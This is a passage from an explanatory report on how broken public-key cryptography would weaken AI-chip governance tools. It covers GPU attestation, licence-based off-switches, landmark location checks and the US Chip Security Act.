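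An attacker who recovered only the attestation key could make fewer false claims than one who recovered the identity key. The GPU derives the attestation key partly from its firmware measurements, and the key's certificate includes an identifier for the firmware. Nvidia's verifier rejects a report whose firmware identifier doesn't match the certificate. A firmware update also gives the GPU a new attestation key, which the attacker would have to recover separately, while the identity key stays the same for the life of the chip.

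AMD's design limits the damage better. An AMD processor signs its reports with a key derived from chip secrets and the firmware version, and AMD certifies that key directly. An attacker who recovers the key can fake reports about the software on that processor at that firmware version, but cannot use it to certify a key for the next version. If a regulator required the latest firmware, the attacker would have to recover a new key after each update. This requirement would help if recovering a key took months, but not if it took an afternoon.

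### Inventing chips that never existed

Nvidia's provisioner key signs the certificate for each GPU's identity key. An attacker who recovered the provisioner key could generate new identity keys on a laptop and certify them as belonging to genuine GPUs. AMD's intermediate key plays the same role for an entire product family. An attacker with a root key could also create new intermediate keys.

Forged chip identities can help someone hide that hardware is missing. With a provisioner key, the smuggler in Malaysia could have shipped all 2,400 chips to China and used a single ordinary server to answer remote checks on their behalf. A dishonest cloud provider could use the same forgery to trick customers into sending their models to a machine that only imitated a protected GPU.

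The registry of public keys that O'Gara and colleagues recommend would stop much of this, because an invented chip's key would not be on the list. Checking the list does not rely on a signature, provided the list reached the regulator safely. A registry of serial numbers alone would not be enough, because the attacker could issue a certificate pairing a real chip's serial number with a new key, and so impersonate that chip without recovering its identity key. Even a registry of public keys would not stop an attacker who has calculated a listed chip's private key.

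An attacker who recovered the key that signs Nvidia's reference values, rather than a chip's identity key, could make altered firmware appear to have the manufacturer's approval. A genuine chip could then send an accurate report and the regulator would still reach the wrong conclusion. The attacker would first have to get the altered firmware past secure boot, which would also require forging a firmware signature.

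### Why nonces and revocation do not help

A nonce protects only against an owner who resends an old report. According to Nertney, Nvidia's service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second report that uses it. But a forger who has already finished the slow part of the attack, recovering the private key, can sign each new nonce as it arrives.

Short-lived keys can help if they expire before an attacker can recover them. Nvidia's attestation service signs its verdicts with a key whose certificate lasts 24 hours, so an attack that took a week would recover the key only after the certificate had expired. But the attacker could instead attack the longer-lived key used to sign that certificate.

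Revocation works when the manufacturer knows which key an attacker has stolen. Calculating a key leaves no trace on the chip, so Nvidia would have no reason to revoke that chip's certificate. If Nvidia did discover a forgery, revoking the certificate would also stop the real chip from passing attestation, though its owner might be innocent. Once attackers could recover any key of a certain type, Nvidia would have to revoke the certificates of every GPU that used it, and the regulator would then have no way to recognise the genuine ones.

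Nvidia cannot revoke an invented chip's certificate, because Nvidia never issued it. Its revocation server can return "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and might return "unknown" for a certificate number that isn't in its records. The forger could avoid this by copying the number of a real certificate. The server signs its responses, so an attacker who recovered its key and controlled the connection could also forge a "good" response. Revoking the provisioner's certificate would invalidate the certificates of the invented chips, but also those of every real chip certified with the same key.

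### Why the secret in the chip can survive

Many newer chips calculate their signing keys at each start-up from a secret fused into the chip, rather than storing the keys permanently. They use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open specification for the root of trust in data-centre chips, describes this process in detail.

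In this simplified description, the chip begins with a fused secret *s*. Before starting the first layer of firmware, it hashes that firmware to get *h*<sub>1</sub> and computes a new secret *c*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*s*, *h*<sub>1</sub>), using HMAC, a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret. For the next layer, it computes *c*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>) in the same way. From each secret it generates a private key *d* and the matching public key *Q* = *dG*, and each layer's private key signs a certificate for the next layer. Each layer receives its own secret but not the one before it. If someone alters the firmware, its hash changes, and so do all the secrets and keys from that point on.

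Shor's algorithm lets the attacker compute the private signing key *d* from the public key *Q*. It does not reveal *c*<sub>2</sub> or any earlier secret, including the fused secret *s*, because *d* is derived from them through one-way functions. Caliptra allows *s* to be 384 random bits, which Grover's algorithm would need about 2<sup>192</sup> steps to find.

An attacker with the identity key can still forge attestations, because a verifier checks only signatures and never sees the chip's secret. The attacker can certify a made-up key for any firmware without knowing what key the real chip would have derived. Caliptra also lets an owner burn extra random values into the fuses after delivery, which gives the chip a new identity that someone who stole the original secret in the supply chain cannot derive. This doesn't help against an attacker who can break public-key cryptography, because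 the new identity has a public key too.

A chip with suitable firmware could derive a post-quantum key from the secret it already has, so the owner might not need to replace the hardware. But verifiers would need evidence that the new public key came from that chip. A signature from the old identity key could provide that evidence before the break, but afterwards a forger could produce the same signature. Owners who waited until after the break would have to enrol each chip again through a process that did not rely on the old keys, such as an in-person inspection.

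This reasoning may not apply to the H100. Nertney states that Nvidia burns the private identity key itself into the chip's fuses. If the H100 has no other secret, an attacker who calculated that key would have everything that makes the chip unique. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says the GPU mixes a "fused secret" with its firmware measurements to produce the attestation key, but much of the design is proprietary, and that secret may be the identity key.

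Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public comment, allows a chip either to derive a key directly or to generate one once and store it, protected by a value that depends on the firmware. The draft also treats key generation as a one-way function, so a recovered signing key still would not reveal the secrets used to generate it.

### How far post-quantum attestation has come

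Standards have adopted post-quantum signatures faster than chips have. Many components, including Nvidia's, use the SPDM protocol to send certificates and signed measurements. *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), an overview from DMTF, the industry body behind the protocol, explains that version 1.4 added the post-quantum signature algorithms ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. A device can now hold separate sets of certificates for different algorithms, such as one for P-256 and another for ML-DSA.

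SPDM 1.4 does not support hybrid signatures, so a device and a verifier must choose either an old algorithm or a new one. If a regulator still accepts the old algorithm, a forger can choose it, and the chip's ML-DSA certificates provide no protection. Regulators would therefore have to refuse all signatures made with the old algorithm, including those from honest owners whose chips could not yet use the new one.

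Post-quantum signatures are also larger. D'Onghia and Lioy report that the largest version of ML-DSA has a 4,627-byte signature and a 2,592-byte public key. A P-384 signature is about 96 bytes. At those sizes, a chain of five certificates would contain about 36 kilobytes of keys and signatures, up from about 1 kilobyte today. A server can handle that easily, but older components may not. SPDM could not split large messages until version 1.2.

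TPMs, which attest to a server's start-up software, are at a similar stage. In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group published a TPM specification that supports attestation keys using ML-DSA. By August it distinguished between "PQC-ready" TPMs, which already meet its post-quantum requirements, and "PQC-upgradable" ones, which an owner can update in the field. The update process must itself resist quantum attack, according to *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026), because an attacker could otherwise forge the update. The group was still preparing to certify such TPMs, so buyers had to rely on vendors' claims. A PQC-ready TPM would not secure the GPU's separate signature.

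Caliptra goes further than SPDM because version 2.1 of its specification requires each certificate to carry two signatures, one made with P-384 and one with ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA. A forger would have to break both algorithms, provided the verifier checks both signatures. CHIPS Alliance tells designers to assume that any algorithm with less than 128 bits of security offers none. If the speculation about an *N*/3 attack is right, P-384 would only just meet that standard.

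According to an edition of the Caliptra specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their cloud chips, and AMD in its server processors. The commitment does not specify which products will have the post-quantum version. Intel introduced quantum-resistant authentication of microcode (the lowest-level instructions in its processors) in 2023. This makes it harder to load false instructions into a processor, but it does not make a TDX quote harder to forge. In *Securing the Future*, Intel promises post-quantum support across all new platforms by 2030.

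Nvidia's documentation from March 2026 still lists P-384 for the GB200 switch system. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the newer NVLink 6 switch and ConnectX-9 network card attest using SPDM 1.1, which predates the protocol's support for post-quantum signatures. A regulator cannot solve this by adding its own certificate chain to the switch system's security chips, because Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from anyone else (Nvidia, 2026).

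## Usage licences and off-switches when the regulator's key is recovered

A forger with the regulator's private key could sign a usage licence for any chip that accepts its signatures. That one key would be enough to keep 2,400 smuggled GPUs running without permission, whereas hiding them by forging attestations takes 2,400 identity keys. No regulator issues such licences yet, so engineers can still choose the algorithm and where the chip stores the regulator's public key.

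### A licence that firmware checks

CNAS and RAND outlined the idea, known as offline licensing, in 2024. CNAS envisaged a security module that ties the chip to a periodically renewed licence key, and suggested that an early version could reach exported chips as a firmware update. Petrie (2024) designed such a version in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It could run on chips already sold if they verify their firmware, block downgrades to older versions and have some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets these requirements.

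A licence is a small signed file that contains the ID of one chip, an ID for the licence and a usage allowance. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts about a week. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use.

1. When the chip starts up, or has used up its last allowance, the firmware looks in the chip's memory for a licence.
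2. The firmware makes four checks. The chip ID must match the chip's own. The licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be reasonable (a negative number would fail). The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute. If one does, the firmware permanently records its ID and adds the allowance to a counter.
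4. The counter falls with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The chip ID prevents an owner from using one licence on more than one chip, and the licence ID prevents an owner from using it twice. Both checks depend on the signature. An owner who has recovered the regulator's private key can read the chip's ID, choose the next licence ID, write in a plausible allowance and sign the file, producing a licence that the chip cannot distinguish from a real one.

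Petrie would ideally record used licences in one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Forged licences also use up fuses, so in principle a forger will run out. However, the regulator has to make each licence cover enough use for the fuses to last an honest owner for the life of the chip. If the firmware accepts forged licences that cover as much use, the fuses will last the forger just as long.

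A forger could also use the rule about licence IDs to disable someone else's chips, an attack Petrie does not discuss. An intruder in a data centre's network could load a forged licence with the highest possible ID. The chip would record that ID and then reject every genuine licence, because the regulator's IDs would all be lower. If the chip stored the ID in one-way fuses, nobody could undo the damage. A chip that accepted only the next ID in sequence would at least slow this attack.

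In RAND's version of offline licensing, according to Ansari, a chip falls to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. The 2,400 smuggled chips would then do the work of 24. Slowing a chip instead of stopping it does less harm to an honest owner whose licence arrives late, but it makes no difference to a forger, who can restore full speed with a forged licence.

### Ten thousand checks on one chip

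A firmware check gives someone with laboratory equipment a single place to attack. To make physical tampering harder, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block independently checks licences and controls a minor but necessary piece of the circuitry, such as a switch that sends data left or right.

A block has no allowance when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip passes to the regulator through the owner. The regulator signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the ECDSA signature before increasing its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops the circuitry it controls when the allowance reaches zero. Petrie made stopping the default because a regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner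 has shielded and disconnected from the internet.

The block stores the regulator's public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the circuit's pattern. Petrie prefers this to writing the key after manufacture, when someone might write the wrong one by accident or on purpose.

Petrie estimates that the circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, plus a small allowance for the rest of the block, each block needs 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

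The estimate of 9,000 gates is too low for a secure signature. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a processor that has 8,958 gates but works on a 163-bit curve. The best published attack would break such a curve in about 2<sup>81</sup> steps, which amounts to about 81 bits of security. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) explains that the US government requires at least 112 bits for signatures. NIST's standard for agreeing on secret keys has dropped all curves shorter than 224 bits for the same reason, according to the security-testing company atsec (2020).

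Petrie uses the 163-bit processor only to estimate size and does not recommend its curve. If gate count grew in proportion to key length, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.7% of an H100 with a 256-bit curve and 1.1% with a 384-bit one. The true figures would probably be higher, because P-256 and P-384 need more complicated arithmetic circuits than Wenger and Hutter's type of curve. Even so, size is a poor reason to choose a short key. If a manufacturer copied the small circuit to save space, a well-funded attacker could break the off-switch using known methods.

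### What one recovered key unlocks

A chip's owner would have to forge the regulator's signature to cheat either of Petrie's designs. The owner can find the regulator's public key in the firmware or, with a microscope, in the mask ROM of a single chip. Hiding the public key would achieve little, because anyone with a few genuine licences can calculate an ECDSA public key from their signatures.

Once the owner has worked out the private key, the 10,000 blocks offer no more protection than one. They all check licences against the same public key, so the owner can collect their nonces and sign a licence for each on an ordinary computer in seconds. Petrie argues that chip locking reverses defenders' usual disadvantage, since an attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip. That is a good argument when the attacker uses lasers or circuit editing, but it doesn't apply to forged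 licences, because the blocks open for a valid signature.

Recovering the key may be expensive, but the owner has to do it only once. If the *N*/3 speculation about elliptic curves is right, Cook's estimate for breaking a 256-bit key is $10 million to $1 billion. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend and at least 10,000 chips to unlock. The attack would cost $1,000 to $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, and $10 to $1,000 per chip for a million. Petrie expected that states might know of secret weaknesses in cryptography, but did not list this among the private project's abilities. However, the discoveries disclosed in December 2026 came from companies.

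Petrie does not specify which curve to use, so the designs would survive a failure of 256-bit curves only if the regulator had chosen a larger one.

After a break, the regulator would want chips to trust a new key. In the firmware design, the manufacturer can put the new key in an update. Honest owners will install it, but an owner who forges licences has a strong reason not to. Normally the regulator could withhold licences until the owner updated the chip, but this owner no longer needs the regulator's licences. Petrie suggests other ways to encourage updates, such as making them a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future chip purchases. These would still work on a company that wanted to keep buying chips legally, though not on a smuggler.

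Nobody can change a key in mask ROM. The regulator would have to keep signing licences with the broken key, because honest owners' chips would accept no other key and would stop working without a licence. Honest owners would still have to obtain licences, but the regulator could no longer control anyone else. The only remedy would be to replace the chips, and Petrie warns that new ones take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to displace older ones.

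No barrier outside the cryptography would stop a forged licence. The designs have to let owners load licences themselves, even on chips with no internet connection, so an owner can load a forged licence the same way as a real one. With the firmware design, an inspector might notice that a chip had recorded licence IDs that the regulator never issued. But the inspector would first have to find the chip, and off-switches are most needed for chips that inspectors can't find.

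### Quorums and separate keys

Petrie's main defence against theft of the regulator's key is to require several regulators to approve each licence. The firmware paper suggests, as an example, two-thirds of an approved group. How well this works against a mathematical break depends on how the regulators combine their approvals.

In one arrangement, each regulator has its own key and the chip checks several separate signatures, so a forger has to recover several private keys. If the chip requires ten signatures, this takes at most ten times as much work as recovering one key, which adds only 3.3 bits of security. Making a single elliptic-curve key seven bits longer would add slightly more security against the published attack. The gain may be even smaller in practice when all the keys use the same curve, because an attacker can reuse much of the work from the first key on the others. With the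 best published method, recovering ten keys takes only about three times as much work as recovering one.

The other arrangement is a threshold signature, in which the regulators hold shares of one private key and jointly produce one ordinary signature. With the small RSA key from earlier, which has the number 33 and the private exponent 7, one regulator could hold the share 3 and another the share 4. If the hash of a licence is 5, the first regulator computes 5<sup>3</sup>, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 26. The second does the same with 5<sup>4</sup> and gets 31. Multiplying 26 by 31 and dividing by 33 leaves the remainder 14, the same signature that the whole key would produce. Neither regulator can sign alone, and a thief would have to steal both shares.

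But the chip still checks the signature against the one public key. An attacker who factors 33 gets the private exponent 7 without needing either share. The same is true of elliptic curves, so a threshold signature does not make a mathematical break any harder, however many governments hold shares. Petrie's papers do not specify which arrangement is meant. The second mentions "multisignature" systems, but engineers use that term for both.

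Separate signatures are more useful if the regulators choose different algorithms. Suppose one regulator signs with RSA, one with P-384 and one with ML-DSA. If the chip needs any two of the three signatures, an attacker with a large quantum computer can forge the RSA and P-384 ones. If it needs all three, the ML-DSA signature stops the attack. The required number of signatures therefore has to be larger than the number of keys that could fail together. However, requiring all three lets any one regulator shut down every chip by refusing to sign or by losing its key.

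The same reasoning applies to proposals for joint control of large training runs. In the versions Ansari describes, a run starts only after all the required parties, or a majority of a group of governments, have signed an approval. No prototype exists. A forged set of approvals would let a developer start a run without the other parties' knowledge. Petrie also suggests that future licences might permit only certain models or types of work, in which case a forger could approve any model or type of work.

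As another precaution, Petrie's second paper proposes giving each batch of chips a different licence key, so that a forger who recovers one key can unlock only one batch. With a million chips in batches of 10,000, unlocking all of them would take 100 keys. This could make the attack unprofitable if each key cost hundreds of millions of dollars to recover, but would hardly matter if each took an afternoon. If the key is stored in mask ROM, the manufacturer would have to change part of the circuit pattern for every new key. This is expensive on advanced chips, so batches would probably be large.

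### How many blocks must resist

Petrie's advice to use different algorithms in different blocks of the same chip is more promising. Some blocks should resist quantum computers, and ideally some should use no cryptography. Petrie also sketches blocks that rely on the symmetric cipher AES or on a store of secret bits shared with the regulator. Mixing P-256 with Ed25519 would be pointless, since the two would probably fail together, and blocks with P-384 or RSA would help only until someone built a large quantum computer.

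The number of blocks that must resist is less clear. Petrie writes that if any part of a chip is broken, the whole computation goes wrong, which implies that a single locked block would be enough. But Petrie concludes in the same paragraph that an attacker would have to disable "the majority" of the blocks, which implies that about half must resist. The number depends on whether software can avoid the locked parts of the chip. Manufacturers already sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off, and an attacker could try the same with locked ones.

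Petrie recommends that several blocks control every path that data can take through the chip. Suppose each path has *k* blocks, all of which must be unlocked for data to pass, and the manufacturer randomly chooses a share *r* of all blocks to use an algorithm that the attacker cannot break. The attacker can then use forged licences to open a share (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the paths.

| Share of blocks that resist | Paths opened, 1 block per path | Paths opened, 3 blocks per path | Paths opened, 5 blocks per path |
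|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

RAND's limit of 1% of normal performance is a convenient target. If performance were proportional to the number of open paths, about 60% of the blocks would have to resist to meet it with five blocks per path, and 78% with three. The real relationship is probably less simple, because a chip with scattered gaps might lose most of its speed long before it lost most of its paths, or software might route around the gaps better than expected.

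A manufacturer can use far fewer resistant blocks by choosing where they go. If each path had five blocks, making one block on every path resistant would keep the whole chip locked, with only 20% of the blocks resistant. If all data had to cross a few connections, such as those to the chip's memory, resistant blocks on those connections alone might be enough.

However, with fewer resistant blocks, the attacker would have less physical work to do. In a chip with 10,000 blocks, of which 2,000 resist, forged licences would open the other 8,000, so the attacker would have to edit at most 2,000 circuits instead of 10,000. If the design relied on ten resistant blocks at the memory connections, ten edits might be enough. The design therefore needs enough resistant blocks to withstand tampering on their own, because only they would still work after a break.

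### Removing the check with forged firmware

In the firmware design, an attacker can also target the key the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. Only secure boot's signature check prevents an owner from replacing the regulator's public key or deleting the licence check. Petrie warns that someone who stole the signing key, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could make altered firmware look genuine. An attacker who broke the signature scheme mathematically could do the same without stealing the key or involving an employee.

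An attacker with this key could write firmware that doesn't check for a licence, sign it and install it on every chip that accepts the key's signatures. The chip's protection against older firmware would not stop this, because the attacker could give the altered firmware a higher version number than any real release. This would be worse for the regulator than forged licences, which the owner has to replace when they expire, because altered firmware removes the limit permanently.

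The licence check is therefore only as strong as the weaker of the two signatures. A regulator could sign licences with ML-DSA and still lose control if the manufacturer signed firmware with P-256. Replacing the regulator's key safely also depends on the firmware key, since the new key arrives in a firmware update. If both keys fail at once, a chip cannot distinguish the manufacturer's updates from an attacker's. RAND's slowdown would be equally exposed if firmware enforced it, because altered firmware could leave out the instruction to slow down.

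The embedded off-switch avoids this problem because its licence check is part of the circuitry. Firmware may collect the nonces and deliver the licences, but the security of Petrie's blocks doesn't depend on anything outside them. Forged firmware could withhold licences and stop the chip, but it could not unlock a block. The security module that CNAS proposes would also avoid the problem if it checks licences with fixed circuits. If it runs its own updatable firmware, however, the key that signs that firmware matters as much as the regulator's.

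Petrie suggests introducing the firmware version first and moving to hardware two to four years later, with the same licence format so that the regulator can keep the same approval process. The regulator should use a new key for the hardware version, however. Otherwise, an attacker who recovered the key for the older chips could also unlock the newer ones, whose key nobody can change.

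## Location checks when a chip's signature can be forged

A location check uses a timing measurement to limit how far away the replying machine can be, and a signature to identify which chip replied. A mathematical break of the signature scheme would leave the timing limit intact, but a smuggler could then move the chip elsewhere and forge its signature on any computer close enough to reply in time.

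### From a delay to a distance

Brass and Aarne worked out how this could apply to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. GPS is poorly suited to data centres, because satellite signals often don't reach the chips and researchers have faked the signals with about $200 of equipment. IAPS therefore recommends "landmarks", servers at known places that exchange messages with the chip over the internet. A simple version has four steps.

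1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The landmark halves the elapsed time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest possible distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, the signal covers at most 2,000 km, so the replying machine is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Congestion, detours and signing time can only delay the reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, so a slow reply proves little. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

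IAPS illustrates the method with a landmark in Osaka and a Japanese company that says its chip is in Tokyo. The table shows what the check could establish in two cases, one where the chip is in Tokyo and one where the company has resold it to a buyer in Shanghai.

| Chip's real location | One-way delay to Osaka | Limit at the speed of light in fibre | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum | Real distance from Osaka |
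|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km | about 400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km | about 1,360 km |

If signals travel at fibre speed, the Tokyo chip cannot be in China. The Shanghai chip could be almost anywhere in East Asia, so the regulator would investigate. The circle around Osaka also includes part of North Korea, but IAPS considers that country's internet connection too poor for a chip there to reply in under 5 milliseconds.

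However, radio and laser links can carry a signal faster than fibre, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. No signal can exceed that speed, which is about 300,000 km per second. Using it, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. After experimenting with real delays, IAPS warned that assuming this speed might prevent more than half of honest chips from proving where they are. A regulator who wanted an unbeatable limit would need landmarks close to the chips.

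### Accuracy and cost

A later implementation plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, is meant to improve accuracy by measuring real networks. Landmarks first measure how long messages take to travel between them over known distances, and the system draws a curve that covers about 95% of the results. Each landmark then measures the delay to the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest. Combining the results from several landmarks narrows the region where the chip could be. The estimates are tighter than the limit set by the speed of light, but they assume the chip uses an ordinary internet connection. A smuggler with a faster private line could make the chip seem closer to a landmark than it is.

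According to the same plan, trials in Europe located machines to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and US trials achieved similar precision with 450. Median accuracy is about 60 miles (97 km), according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which is enough to identify the right country almost every time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing another news site, attributes a best-case figure of about 20 miles (32 km) to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Even that accuracy would not distinguish two neighbouring data centres.

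Developers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The article gives no accuracy figure, so the demonstration mainly shows that existing chips can take part. It provides little evidence of how well the method would withstand a dishonest owner.

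IAPS estimated in 2024 that the world would need several dozen landmarks at most. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, for a total of less than $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also puts the number needed for good worldwide accuracy below 500. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer.

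### What a forged signature changes

The distance calculation uses neither RSA nor elliptic curves, and recovering a private key does not make signals travel faster. The distance limit therefore holds after any cryptographic break, as long as the landmark does the timing and the chip's owner cannot predict the nonce. An owner who could predict it could have a distant machine reply early and seem closer. IAPS also describes a version in which the chip sends the first message and includes the current time. A forger could put a later time in that message to make a distant machine seem close. The implementation plan avoids this by using the landmarks' clocks.

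In the implementation plan, landmarks sign their distance estimates and share them with one another, so someone who could forge those signatures could invent measurements. Landmarks are easier to fix than chips, because they are ordinary servers whose operator can install new software or give each one a symmetric key.

The signature is the only evidence of which chip replied, so a location check can't identify the chip if signatures can be forged. Suppose the smuggler in Malaysia has shipped all 2,400 GPUs to China and left one ordinary server in the data centre, which signs replies with the GPUs' recovered identity keys. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives each reply within 1 millisecond. This correctly places the replying machine within 100 km, but that machine is the server, not one of the GPUs. Adding landmarks or improving their timing would only locate the server more precisely.

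Forgery is a much better way to cheat than the methods IAPS considered. An owner can already distort the timing by slowing messages down, or by speeding them up over "dark fibre", private cable that avoids internet congestion. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. In one published experiment, added delays shifted a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted it by about 700 km. These methods work best when the chip is fairly close to where its owner claims it is, whereas forgery works at any distance. Forgery also defeats the implementation plan's secondary checks, which trace the route of the messages and consult internet providers, because the server really is in Malaysia and the route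 would look normal.

In some designs, an owner could cheat without breaking any cryptography. Most GPUs cannot communicate with landmarks, so in the implementation plan the server's main processor does it for them. If the GPU signed only the start of the connection and the processor answered the timed messages, the GPU could be in another country. To prevent this, the GPU must authenticate every timed reply, so under the plan the processor should pass on only messages the GPU has signed.

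When a chip signs its reply during the timed exchange, the signing time adds to the measured delay. A regulator might subtract 5 milliseconds from each measurement to allow for a slow chip. While signatures are secure, only the real chip can use that allowance. After a break, a forger with a faster computer could sign almost instantly and be nearly 500 km farther away than the calculation suggests. Post-quantum signatures that take longer to make would need a larger allowance or closer landmarks.

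A partial break would defeat a location check only if it affected the key that signs the reply. If only 256-bit curves failed, a check that used an Nvidia GPU's P-384 identity key would still work. But the implementation plan calls for storing the chip's certificates in a TPM, and many older TPMs offer only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. A check that relied on a TPM's P-256 key would fail even though the GPU's own key was still secure. A large quantum computer would defeat checks that used either key.

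### What could still expose the smuggler

The smuggler would keep the real chip from replying, because two replies under the same identity from opposite sides of the world would show the regulator that at least one machine was an impostor. A chip in China can work without contacting a landmark unless something in it blocks computation until it passes a check. Even then, the server in Malaysia could pass the check and forward the landmark's signed permission to China.

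A chip that timed the landmark's messages itself would detect the delay from the detour, but if the landmark's signature could also be forged, the chip's owner could answer from a fake landmark nearby. Checking for duplicate chip identities would mainly catch someone who used the identity of a chip still in honest use. The regulator would then have to identify the genuine machine without relying on the signatures.

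A second test is to request a calculation that an H100 can finish much faster than an ordinary server. The smuggler could forward the task to a real chip, but Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so the round trip through fibre would add at least 25 milliseconds. This delay would be noticeable if the calculation normally took 10 milliseconds, but not if it took ten seconds and varied by a few percent.

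The smuggler could also keep one real H100 in Malaysia and use it to answer for all 2,400 identities in turn. The regulator would therefore have to test all 2,400 at once, which would interrupt customers' work. Passing would prove only that someone had the computing power of 2,400 H100s near the landmark, unless the regulator could also recognise each GPU by its physical traits. Still, a smuggler who had to keep that much computing power in Malaysia would gain little by sending the original chips to China. The test is therefore useful for catching large shipments, but much less useful for catching a few missing chips.

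A site visit is more reliable, since an inspector can see that a single server has replaced 2,400 GPUs. But visits would have to be repeated and unannounced, because the smuggler in the Malaysian case installed the real chips for the inspectors and shipped them afterwards. Transformer describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, as extremely short of resources. Location checks are supposed to help by showing BIS which sites look suspicious, but a smuggler with forged signatures would pass the checks and be less likely to get a visit.

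### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It covers high-performance AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 (CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42–0, according to the legislative tracker Legis1. By July 2026, senators expected to add the Act to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)).

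*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the Act became law, the Commerce Department would have to require exporters to track their advanced AI chips, either by checking locations or by monitoring inventories.

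The Act might not require any signatures. Its definition of a security mechanism includes physical checks as well as software, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and companies could choose which to use. A break in public-key cryptography would not affect a company that relied on site visits. Heritage expects the technical options to rely on remote attestation, in which case they would share its weaknesses.

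*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. This answers a common industry objection, but it also means that a smuggled chip could keep working without ever contacting a landmark.

Supporters argue that location checks would let the United States export more chips. Without them, CAIS Action Fund contends, BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which drives buyers to Chinese alternatives, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but according to Faisal, he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

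Industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "burdensome" in a July 2025 letter and asked for a review of their technical feasibility first. Other critics fear that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead. Hoefer warns in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted US companies, and prefers better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services. CSET adds that a location check cannot show who is using a chip over the internet.

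The objection that location checks are infeasible looks weak after the H100 demonstration, at least for honest owners. Hoefer's warning about fragility is more serious if signatures can be forged, because another machine could then reply in the chip's place, and the supporters' accuracy figures describe only how well landmarks can locate the machine that replies. Vetting customers and resellers would still work, though it did not stop the shell company in Malaysia.

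### Nvidia's software and the missing algorithm

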